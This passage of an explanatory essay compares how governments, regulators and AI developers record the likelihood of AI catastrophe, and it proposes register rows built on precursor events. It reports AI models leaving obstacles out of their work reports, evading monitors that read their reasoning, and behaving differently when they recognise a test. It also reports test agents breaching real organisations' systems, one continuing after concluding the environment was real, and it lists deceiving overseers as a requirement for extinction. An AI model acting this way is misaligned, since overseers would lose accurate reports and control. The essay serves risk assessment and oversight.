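The government could presumably publish a likelihood band for loss of control without describing the scenario in detail. It may have good reasons to keep parts of the register secret, such as a description of how somebody could use AI to attack the power grid. But it also has to protect sensitive material when it publishes the National Risk Register, and the Cabinet Office said in 2023 that it had withheld such information in only a small number of cases.

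The government is already spending money on the risk without having published a likelihood. When another MP asked how departments were coordinating their preparations for loss of control, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) mainly described research in the reply, *Artificial Intelligence*. The AI Security Institute studies whether models are gaining the ability to evade human control and how prone they are to misbehave, and it supports a fund of up to £27 million for work on making AI systems follow their developers' intentions. A government can justify spending £27 million if it thinks the risk is serious and the research is promising, but it would need a clearer idea of the likelihood to decide whether to spend £27 million or £27 billion.

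### A warning in words

The most prominent official statement was a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) sent to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the end of November. He read its conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day. The institute believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, with potentially significant harm (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

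This is better than the bare row in two respects. "On the current course" tells readers which controls are assumed, so they know the institute isn't counting on a treaty or a new law. The letter also describes something that comes before a disaster, which a government might be able to prevent. But the sentence gives no time period or probability. "Could" is compatible with a chance of 2% or 90%, and "highly uncertain" describes how much the institute knows, not how likely it thinks the outcome is.

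Inc. Russia (2026), a business news site, reports that the letter drew on three years of research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations. The institute acknowledged that much of the data came from the developers' internal estimates, and that shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress. These caveats would be useful in a register because they show which evidence would change the assessment.

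The November letter is difficult to compare with earlier statements. In January, the House of Lords Library wrote that experts disagreed about when, if ever, AI systems that undermine human control would become a significant risk. The letter is more worrying, but nobody could calculate from the two documents whether the risk had risen by a tenth or tenfold. They also have different authors and refer to slightly different events.

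### Europe's Code of Practice

The European Union asks developers for an explicit estimate. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

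For each one, the company develops scenarios of how harm might occur, gathers evidence, tests the model, and then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. This is close to the order that ISO recommends, and it rules out beginning with somebody's p(doom). The company may express the result as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format. The estimate can be quantitative, qualitative or something in between, so all three of these invented entries for loss of control could be acceptable:

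- "Moderate"
- "Probability: unlikely; impact: high"
- "Probability: 1–5%; damage: €1–10 billion"

Only the third would let a regulator see whether two companies had reached the same conclusion. The Code requires companies to consider probability but lets them keep the number vague. That may have been unavoidable, because there is no accepted method for calculating the probability of loss of control, and requiring a percentage might have produced guesses that looked precise.

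The Code is firmer about deciding whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the four risks, a company must set measurable tiers in advance, defined by what a model can do. It may also define them using risk estimates or the model's tendencies. At least one tier must be above the model's present level, so that the company describes the next danger point before the model reaches it. The company must then explain why the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in its tests and weaknesses in its safeguards. If the risks are not acceptable, it must reduce them before going ahead with the model.

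Companies also estimate when they will reach the next tier, and the Code allows them to use probability distributions, forecasts and surveys for this. A survey of AI researchers could therefore be used formally in Europe as evidence of when a dangerous ability will arrive. Its estimate of extinction risk would be much less useful, because the Code concerns the risk from one company's model, while the survey covered AI in general.

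Companies send their full reports to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so outsiders may never see the results.

### State laws in the US

California's legislators set a much lower bar for catastrophe than most researchers do. Under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve the model doing one of three things:

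1. giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carrying out a cyber attack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
3. evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition identifies events and a level of harm, so it is far more specific than "AI causes human extinction". It doesn't give a time period or a percentage probability. Its only test of likelihood is whether the risk is "foreseeable and material", and lawyers could disagree about whether a 0.5% chance is material.

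New York's legislature passed a similar bill in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. The governor signed it that December after negotiating amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

Extinction would far exceed California's threshold, but the law might not cover every way AI could cause it. The definition would exclude a slow loss of human influence that involved no single incident, though it would probably include an AI-assisted pandemic.

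California's definition of a catastrophe also includes far smaller events than the definition in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, which set its threshold for deaths at 1 million.

California also requires large developers to publish a framework explaining the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law doesn't specify how to express likelihood, so a developer can comply by rating it in words instead of numbers.

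### What the developers publish

AI developers publish two main types of safety document. A framework sets out the company's rules, and a system card describes the tests and safeguards for a particular model. None of the three leading developers appears to have stated a probability of extinction in either.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses two capability thresholds. In the April 2025 version, a model reached "High" if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create unprecedented new ones. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Like other capability thresholds, these do not account for the chance that anyone will use a model to cause such harm.

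OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two models, Astra and the smaller Sol. It groups their dangerous capabilities into three categories:

| Category | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Critical |
| Biology and chemistry | High | High |
| AI self-improvement | High | Below High |

The percentages in the card measure test performance, not the likelihood of a disaster. One test used flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine that had become public between June and August. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The 53.5% is the success rate when testers ask the model to attack, so it cannot serve as the likelihood in a risk register. The chance of a real disaster also depends on how many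 people try, whether the safeguards stop them, and how quickly the victims repair their systems.

The categories can hide large changes. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, which is the highest level, so the new model got the same rating despite a 70% higher success rate on the browser test. A model rated Critical can still fail to break into some systems. In separate tests by the security firm Irregular, neither model defeated a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

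A threshold rating is closer to an inherent risk than a residual one, because it describes the model's abilities before OpenAI restricts them. The company's controls include tighter limits on what the models will help with in cybersecurity, better isolation of its research systems, and a central system, Control Room, that monitors the models' work and can stop it. OpenAI hasn't published a probability of severe harm with these controls in place, so readers can't tell how much the controls reduce the risk.

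OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol reports evidence that some of the company's controls have weakened. When reporting on their work, both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they had met. In early tests, they were also easier to talk into breaking their rules, so OpenAI adjusted them. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was in a test. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, the blogger thezvi also points to its finding that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

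These findings belong in the controls column of a register, and a p(doom) would not include them. They also affect how far to trust the ratings, since good test results may not carry over to ordinary use if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading for this reason, and argues that similar scores across successive models could mean that developers are losing ground. He thinks the new models probably don't deserve a Critical rating for biology, but he isn't confident, and an outsider can hardly settle this without access to the models and the full results.

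Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) similarly uses "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. Because they describe risk before mitigation, these levels are a kind of inherent rating. The framework covers misuse, such as help with weapons or cyber attacks, and misalignment, where a model might use its reasoning to get around human control.

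Anthropic goes further and rates the risk itself. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it rates the risk from misalignment "low". A year earlier, in a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work, it said there was a very low but not completely negligible risk of the model contributing significantly to a later catastrophe. That rating accounted for monitoring and other safeguards, so it was closer to a residual risk.

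If the two ratings refer to the same risk, that risk has gone up, but readers can't tell by how much. "Very low" might have meant one in a million and "low" one in a thousand, or the two might differ by a factor of two. Neither rating covers extinction from AI in general, because Anthropic assessed only its own models, not what its competitors might build.

People connected with these companies do state probabilities in a personal capacity. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the company's safety practices. In lectures in November, he said the odds of an AI takeover would be roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could (Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He hopes people will do better but thinks the risk would remain exceptionally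 high even with realistic policies.

Christiano's figure can't go in OpenAI's records as the company's estimate of extinction, because he was speaking only for himself and a takeover need not kill everyone. His estimate is also about where the whole industry is heading, while the card for GPT-6.2 is about what two existing models can do. His figure does include a condition about controls, which makes it clearer than most.

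### How the records compare

| Record | Event | Period | Form of likelihood | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Risk Register | Reasonable worst case of an acute risk | Two or five years | Percentage band | Reflects current efforts to prevent the risk |
| Chronic Risks Analysis | No single event; a range of harms from AI | Short and longer term, without dates | None | Lists examples |
| DSIT's AI risk register | Includes loss-of-control scenarios | Not public | Not public | Has owners and mitigations; details not public |
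| AI Security Institute's letter | AI advances faster than people can control it | None | "Could" | Assumes the current course |
| EU Code of Practice | Scenarios for each risk, including loss of control | Not fixed | Number, range or words | Companies decide on acceptability with a safety margin |
| California's law | One incident with over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | None | "Foreseeable and material" | Developers describe their own |
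| OpenAI's system card | A model reaches a capability threshold | At release | High or Critical, for capability only | Rates capability first, then describes safeguards |
| Google DeepMind's framework | A model reaches a critical capability level | When tested | Reached or not reached | Assumes no mitigations |
| Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report | A model contributes to a later catastrophe | Not fixed | Words | Takes safeguards into account |
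| Saeri and colleagues' study | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | Five years | Average percentage | Gives figures with and without further measures |

The study by Saeri and colleagues is the only record in the table with a defined level of harm, a period, a percentage and two sets of controls. It is also the only one that nobody has to act on. The governments and companies that must act on the other records mostly use bands, thresholds or words.

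### The case for leaving the number out

AI developers have some good reasons to use capability thresholds instead of probabilities of extinction. A developer can test now whether its model finds security flaws in a browser, and others can repeat the test, but nobody can test whether the chance of extinction is 5%. A threshold also lets people agree on a response without agreeing on a probability. Two engineers who put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and 50% could both accept that a model capable of hacking into power stations needs better security.

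People also tend to drop the conditions attached to a number when they repeat it, as the press did with Geoffrey Hinton's tentative 10%. If the British government published "loss of control: 3%", many people would remember the figure and forget the scenario, the period and the uncertainty. Officials are aware of the problem. According to the House of Lords Library, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, raised the possibility in October 2025 of AI systems evading human control, and said he was choosing his words carefully because of the risk of hype and scaremongering.

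A developer can also study only the part of the risk that it contributes. It might reasonably worry that any percentage it published would be cited in a lawsuit, and that worry would tempt it to choose a low one. It would have less room to understate a test result.

### The trouble with words

The main objection to verbal ratings is that nobody can check them. Suppose that a developer rates the risk of a serious incident as "low" for each of 20 models, and one of them causes one. If "low" meant a 1% chance, there was about an 18% chance of at least one incident among the 20, so the ratings would look slightly doubtful. If it meant 20%, the developer should have expected about four incidents, so the ratings would look too pessimistic. Unless "low" is defined, the developer can claim that its ratings were right.

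Readers also can't compare likelihood labels across sources. The British government describes the 5% to 25% band as a "high" likelihood when it discusses a pandemic, while Infosecurity Magazine gives the label for the same band as "highly unlikely". Both labels can be defended, since 5% to 25% is high for a national disaster and low for most other things. But unless the percentages appeared beside the labels, an official would put two risks in the same band at opposite ends of a register.

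Different organisations also use similar words for different things. "High" describes a likelihood in the British register and a capability in OpenAI's framework, where it is the lower of the two thresholds. Anthropic's "low" describes a risk. A red, amber and green chart that combined all three ratings would have no clear meaning.

Capability thresholds avoid part of this problem because a developer can define them precisely and outsiders can test whether a model meets them, but somebody has to choose where to set them.

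Developers decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to their own limits, according to a letter from the AI Security Institute reported by Inc. Russia. The institute said it would propose voluntary industry standards within weeks, covering the monitoring of advanced models, openness about automated research, and risk management. If those standards included a common scale, a government could at least tell whether one company's "low" meant the same as another's "moderate".

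## What would a usable entry look like?

A more useful register would replace the bare row with several rows for precursor events, which are smaller, observable events that lie on a path to the catastrophe. Nobody can check a likelihood for extinction against experience. But an AI developer can find out whether one of its systems broke into somebody else's computer last year, estimate how often that will happen next year, and try to prevent it. Here are three possible replacements for "AI causes human extinction":

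| Route to extinction | Precursor event | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system escapes human control | An AI agent acts on an outside system without authorisation | The agent's developer; the system's owner |
| Someone uses AI to make a pathogen | A user gets past a model's safeguards and obtains serious help with a biological weapon | The developer, if it monitors use |
| People can no longer take decisions back from AI | A drill shows that an electricity company's staff cannot run the grid without AI | The company; its regulator |

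(An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running programs or sending messages.)

All three events would be worth preventing even if none of them led to extinction, so an organisation can justify the rows without first settling the argument about p(doom).

### Tracing a path from hazard to harm

To choose precursor events sensibly, an organisation needs an account of how a hazard leads to harm. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that develops risk management methods for AI, call this risk modelling in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). It combines scenario building, which sets out the steps from hazard to harm, with risk estimation, which gives each scenario a likelihood and a severity. They stress that a model's capabilities are sources of risk, not risks themselves, so a high score on a hacking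 test would belong in the source column of a register.

Touzet and colleagues consider ISO 31000 less relevant here than safety standards because it mainly addresses risks to an organisation. A row would look much the same under either, since a safety engineer would also want to know the source, event, consequence and likelihood.

Another approach is to adapt probabilistic risk assessment, the part-by-part method that nuclear engineers use. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain that this is difficult because a modern AI system is hard to divide into components with separate functions and might fail in ways that were not on anyone's diagram. They compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

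Their version starts with an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect. Assessors trace paths forwards from these features to possible harms, and backwards from harms to the features that would make them possible, recording their evidence and assumptions as they go. They then estimate likelihood in broad bands, each covering about an order of magnitude, because there is too little data for a precise percentage.

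Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, summarise the suggested calculation as:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

Multiplying invented inputs of 90%, 2% and 2% gives 0.036%. An assessor might record this as "0.01% to 0.1%", since nobody could justify a figure as precise as 0.036%.

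### SaferAI's six steps

Murray and colleagues, who also work at SaferAI, divide the path more finely. Suppose that a government wants to know how much AI adds to the damage from ransomware, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment. The six steps would be:

1. **Choose the scenarios.** Modellers consider combinations of attacker, target and method, and select a representative set. One might be criminal gangs using ransomware against small hospitals.
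2. **Break each scenario into quantities.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. **Estimate the risk without AI.** This is the baseline.
4. **Choose indicators.** An indicator is something testers can measure, such as a model's score on a set of hacking problems.
5. **Estimate the effect of AI.** Experts judge how much a given score would change each quantity. They use a version of the Delphi technique, and give a range as well as a most likely value.
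6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer draws a value from each range, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times to show how widely the result could vary.

Here is the hospital scenario with invented figures, using only the most likely values:

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 20 | 20 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 50 | 60 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 30% |
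| Chance of then spreading through it | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of then avoiding detection | 40% | 50% |
| Successful attacks per year | 40 | 90 |
| Damage per year, at £500,000 an attack | £20 million | £45 million |

AI adds £25 million a year in this example. The largest proportional increase is in the chance of getting in, so a health ministry might start by helping hospitals secure their logins.

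Murray and colleagues suggest their method could support a claim such as "we can be 90% confident" that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion if a model scores above X on a benchmark. X is a placeholder, so the example illustrates a format rather than a finding. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, summarise a companion study that applied the method to cyber attacks. The study found that AI increased the risk across the types of attack it covered, in some cases by making attackers more capable and in others by letting them attack more often or with less skill.

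People can check a numerical forecast of this kind, unlike a verbal rating or a p(doom). If modellers predict that AI will multiply the damage tenfold and the damage barely changes, they can look for the mistake in their risk model.

The method covers less than the bare row does. Murray and colleagues intend it for cyber attacks, biological and similar weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but so far they have tested it mainly on cyber attacks. They don't claim it works for diffuse harms that build up over time, so it probably wouldn't cover the electricity company's growing dependence on AI.

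### What the models leave out

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts on the problems that remain. One problem is that a model covers only the scenarios somebody chose to include, so its total may be a lower bound on the risk. Such an estimate can still help an organisation decide which safeguard to buy first, but it is poor evidence that an AI system is safe, for which one would want an upper bound.

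Most of the current risk models also treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues think modellers can rarely justify. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so multiplying the separate chances would give too low an answer, as with the reactor's backup generators. Modelling these links takes a lot of work, because five inputs have 10 pairs that might be related and ten inputs have 45.

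The most serious difficulty is validation, because the catastrophes in these AI risk models have not happened and nobody has documented the near misses well. Researchers can test some parts of the models, for instance by measuring how much better novices do at a hacking task when they have access to an AI system. Loss of control is harder to test because it has no past cases and no standard list of steps like the one security researchers use for cyber attacks.

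Expert judgement fills many of the gaps, but few people understand both AI and, say, the defences of a hospital network. Some modellers are therefore trying language models as substitute experts. Jackson and colleagues report some promising results, but also point out that relying on AI systems to estimate the risks from AI is circular.

Adding more detail doesn't necessarily help, since a model with fifty guesses may only look more accurate than one with five. The workshop participants preferred to compare several different models. Two models' estimates of the annual damage might differ tenfold, yet both might predict that better monitoring would prevent more of it than staff training would. That shared prediction might be enough for a manager who has to choose between the two measures.

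### An event that people can count

Sinkewicz (2026), in *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*, reported Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July, days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Anthropic's models were taking part in security exercises with fictional targets. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open, and they entered real systems without authorisation.

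Unlike extinction, this event has been counted. Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving six runs. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, or one affected run in 23,500. Both rates are correct, so a register that uses either has to state its unit.

The number of runs matters as much as the number of incidents. If two developers each report three incidents in a year, but one carried out 10,000 runs and the other 10 million, the first had an incident rate a thousand times as high. Someone who saw only the counts would conclude that their agents were equally safe. Similarly, if a developer's count doubles from one year to the next, its agents may have become more dangerous, or it may have run twice as many tests.

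The total covers runs in which Claude "could have obtained internet access", according to the company's statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). The rate therefore doesn't apply to tests on a properly sealed network. It also doesn't apply to customers' use of Claude, since most customers don't ask it to break into things.

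A count of incidents also depends on how hard people look for them. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure, and two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything. The earliest incident was in April, but Anthropic would have honestly entered zero if it had filled in this row in June. Jackson and colleagues mention NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model for collecting such reports through a trusted third party, because companies may hesitate to report directly to a regulator. A similar system for AI would be far more useful if it also collected the number of runs.

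Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, and says that none of the models was trying to escape or pursuing its own goals. That is a good reason not to describe them as a loss of control. But Help Net Security reports that in one incident the model continued after concluding that it was probably in a real environment, while Hamit reports that in another the model stopped after reaching the same conclusion. Even if these incidents were not on a path to catastrophe, whether an agent stops at that point is relevant to more serious scenarios, and a developer can count that too.

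### A developer's row

Suppose that an AI developer plans 20,000 security tests next year in which an agent might be able to reach the internet. It has no incident records of its own, so it borrows Anthropic's rate. At that rate it should expect about 0.43 incidents. If incidents occur independently, the chance of at least one is:

$$1 - e^{-20{,}000 \times 3/141{,}006} \approx 0.35$$

Three incidents are too few to establish a rate precisely. A standard 95% interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, and putting those numbers into the formula in place of the 3 gives a range of 8% to 71%. The developer, its controls and its plans are invented, but its row might read:

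| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Agents that can find and exploit security flaws; test networks that may have a route to the internet |
| Event | During a security test, an agent enters an outside computer system without its owner's permission |
| Consequence | Ranges from brief access with no lasting damage, through theft of passwords and customer data, to disruption of an essential service |
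| Period | Next 12 months; 20,000 planned runs |
| Likelihood | 35% for at least one incident, with existing controls; range 8% to 71% |
| Strength of knowledge | Weak: three incidents at another company, whose tests and controls may differ |
| Existing controls | Isolated test network; instructions that limit the agent to named targets; staff read a sample of transcripts |
| Owner | Head of evaluations, who can stop any test |
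| Treatment | By March, an automatic check before every run that the network is closed; automated screening of all transcripts; the same rules for outside testing firms |
| Likelihood after treatment | About 4%, if the new measures prevent nine incidents in ten |
| Warning signs | An agent tries to contact an address outside the test; a network check fails; an agent's written reasoning mentions that a target may be real |
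| Review trigger | An incident here or at another developer; a much more capable model; a new testing firm; otherwise every quarter |

The 35% is the chance of any incident, including a trivial one, so pairing it with the worst consequence in the row would wrongly imply a 35% chance of disrupting an essential service. If the developer scores its risks, it should put the severe outcomes in a separate row with a lower likelihood.

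The strength of knowledge is weak, as it was for the bare row, but here the developer can improve it by logging every run and comparing results with other companies. Its own records would take a while to become useful, because a year of 20,000 runs without an incident would still be compatible with a true rate as high as about 1 in 6,700. Several developers would learn much more by pooling their figures, if they agreed on what to count.

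The review triggers follow the workshop participants' general view that organisations should update risk models when the evidence changes, not only on fixed dates. A quarterly review alone might leave the row unchanged for weeks after the release of a more capable model. Anthropic responded much faster when it noticed suspicious transcripts. It halted its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and found all three incidents the next day.

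### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

A government that wants to record extinction itself as a possible consequence has a harder task, because it first needs a scenario to assess. RAND, an American research organisation, tried to supply some in its report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team doubted that forecasts of the probability of extinction were much use to policymakers. It tried instead to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The team examined only whether AI could kill everyone and did not consider whether it would try.

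The team examined three scenarios:

| Scenario | What the team concluded |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction; there are too few warheads, and people are too numerous and dispersed |
| Engineered pathogens | The team could not rule out extinction, but AI would also have to reach and kill the communities that isolated themselves |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | Extreme greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, but AI's role in producing them is unclear |

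Killing everyone is much harder than killing nearly everyone. Vermeer points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for humanity to recover.

Vermeer's team at RAND concluded that an AI system would have to meet all four of the same conditions to cause human extinction in any of the three scenarios. It would have to aim to cause extinction, gain control of key physical systems, persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and be able to keep operating without human maintenance.

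The requirement for a deliberate objective is the most debatable. RAND argues that people would adapt and survive unless something kept hunting them down. But an AI system might destroy the conditions for human life as a side effect of some other goal, as in the forecasting tournament's scenario, where an AI cooled the planet to make its computers run faster. Such a system would have no reason to stop when only a few people were left, even though it had never set out to kill them. RAND's three scenarios also involve known dangers, so they can't rule out extinction by some technology that doesn't exist yet.

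### A government's row without a likelihood

A government could base a row on RAND's pathogen scenario. The figures, owner and dates here are again invented:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | AI systems that can help to design or release pathogens; people or AI systems that would use them to do so |
| Event | Someone, or an AI system, releases an engineered pathogen with substantial help from AI |
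| Consequence | Ranges from a local outbreak to human extinction |
| Scenario for the worst consequence | Several pathogens spread worldwide, and further attacks then reach the communities that have isolated themselves |
| Period | Five years |
| Likelihood of the event | 0.5%; strength of knowledge weak |
| Likelihood of extinction | Not assessed: no past cases, no tested model of the final steps, and wide disagreement among experts. Cannot exceed 0.5% by this route if the estimate for the event is right |
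| Existing controls | Checks on orders for synthetic DNA; disease surveillance; safety tests of advanced models |
| Owner | Health security minister |
| Treatment | Make the DNA checks compulsory; expand disease surveillance; stockpile protective equipment |
| Warning signs | See the indicators below |
| Review trigger | Any indicator; a serious outbreak of uncertain origin; otherwise every year |
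| Note on the worst consequence | AI researchers' median answer in 2023 was 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI by any route, with no time limit. Not used in the rating |

The entry "not assessed" is more useful than a blank cell because it comes with a reason, which someone can later recheck. Officials would have to ensure that their software didn't treat the entry as a zero. If a spreadsheet sorted the register by likelihood and put unassessed rows at the bottom, extinction would be listed below minor risks such as late deliveries and broken lifts.

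Extinction by this route requires somebody or something to release a pathogen, so it can't be more probable than the release. On the national register's scale, 0.5% scores 2, so extinction by this route would score 2 at most. This upper limit is only as reliable as the estimate for the release, and it doesn't apply to other routes.

Officials can sometimes also get a limit from the absence of past events. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on that risk. But such a bound can be very loose. If a type of attack had not occurred for 30 years, its yearly chance could still have been almost 10%. AI may also have changed the chance since then, which would make the years without an attack a poor guide. Officials who enter a range should not replace it with its midpoint, because that would turn "0% to 10%" into a 5% estimate that nobody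 had made.

Indicators can prompt action without any likelihood at all. RAND's list of four requirements is a reasonable starting point, although the signs and responses in this table are illustrations and not RAND's:

| What the AI system would need | Sign to watch for | Response agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | A model keeps pursuing a seriously harmful goal after its developer has tried to remove it | The developer delays release, and government testers examine the model |
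| Control of key physical systems | An AI agent can operate a biological laboratory without a person's approval | The regulator requires human approval for each order and experiment |
| The ability to deceive people and avoid detection | A model hides its actions from monitors in a realistic test | The developer adds independent monitoring before wider use |
| The ability to operate without people | Robots keep a data centre running for a month without staff | Ministers reopen the assessment of extinction |

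As with capability thresholds, officials can agree on these responses without agreeing on a probability. The government should settle them in advance, since it will be under more pressure to dismiss a sign once a company has a product waiting for release. Touzet and colleagues found a similar combination in the five industries they studied, including aviation and nuclear power. Each industry assesses most risks by probability but sets firm requirements for events it considers unacceptable. The researchers warn that such requirements are harder to enforce for AI, because developers can't yet inspect a system to verify that it will never do a particular thing.

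The treatments don't depend on a likelihood of extinction either. Vermeer recommends better pandemic surveillance, fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases and more research on AI safety. Most of these would reduce dangers that exist with or without AI. He opposes shutting down AI development, arguing that people shouldn't give up benefits they care a great deal about because of such an uncertain catastrophe. Someone who thought the catastrophe was likely could accept the rest of RAND's analysis and still disagree with him about a shutdown.

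### Where the stated probability can still appear

The survey's 5% can go in the government's row, in the note on the worst consequence. The note gives the group surveyed, the date, the outcome and the lack of a time limit, so readers can see that the figure covers a broader question than the row. A careful official would also add the superforecasters' much lower figure, because citing only one survey could mislead readers about how much experts agree.

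A stated probability can also be a reason to open an assessment. A government might require an official to investigate within six months if a substantial group of specialists puts the chance of a national catastrophe above 0.1% and no row covers it. The median forecasts of the tournament's experts and superforecasters would both exceed that threshold. The official might then conclude that the specialists were wrong. RAND's project was somewhat similar, because the team distrusted the published forecasts but still took the danger seriously enough to look for ways it could happen.

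### Why the rows don't add up to 5%

Adding up all the precursor rows would not give a reliable p(doom), partly because the rows cover only the routes people have thought of. Routes can also combine. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes RAND's observation that a pathogen might not need to be more than 99% lethal if somebody also launched nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres. A register with one row for pandemics and another for nuclear war could correctly record that neither would kill everyone, and still miss the danger from both together.

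Adding the rows also ignores shared causes. Suppose two precursor events each have a 10% chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 19% and the chance of both is 1%. If they always occur together because they share a cause, such as a failure of the developer's monitoring system, the chance of at least one and the chance of both are each 10%. The rows add up to 20% in either case, so the total doesn't reflect the tenfold difference in the chance of both events happening, which may be the most dangerous situation. Nobody knows whether overlaps inflate the total more than missing routes reduce it.

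Even a complete set of rows would leave out the steps between an incident and extinction. The developer's 35% is the chance that an agent enters an outside system. Somebody would still have to estimate how often such an incident leads to everyone's death, with no past case to base this on. This row would contribute 0.000035% to the total if the estimate were one in a million, and 0.035% if it were one in a thousand.

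For the same reason, a developer that cut the chance of an incident from 35% to 4% couldn't claim to have cut its contribution to extinction risk by nearly 90%. Checking that the network is closed would stop an agent that accidentally got out through an open connection, but it might do much less to stop one that was determined to escape and able to find its own way out.
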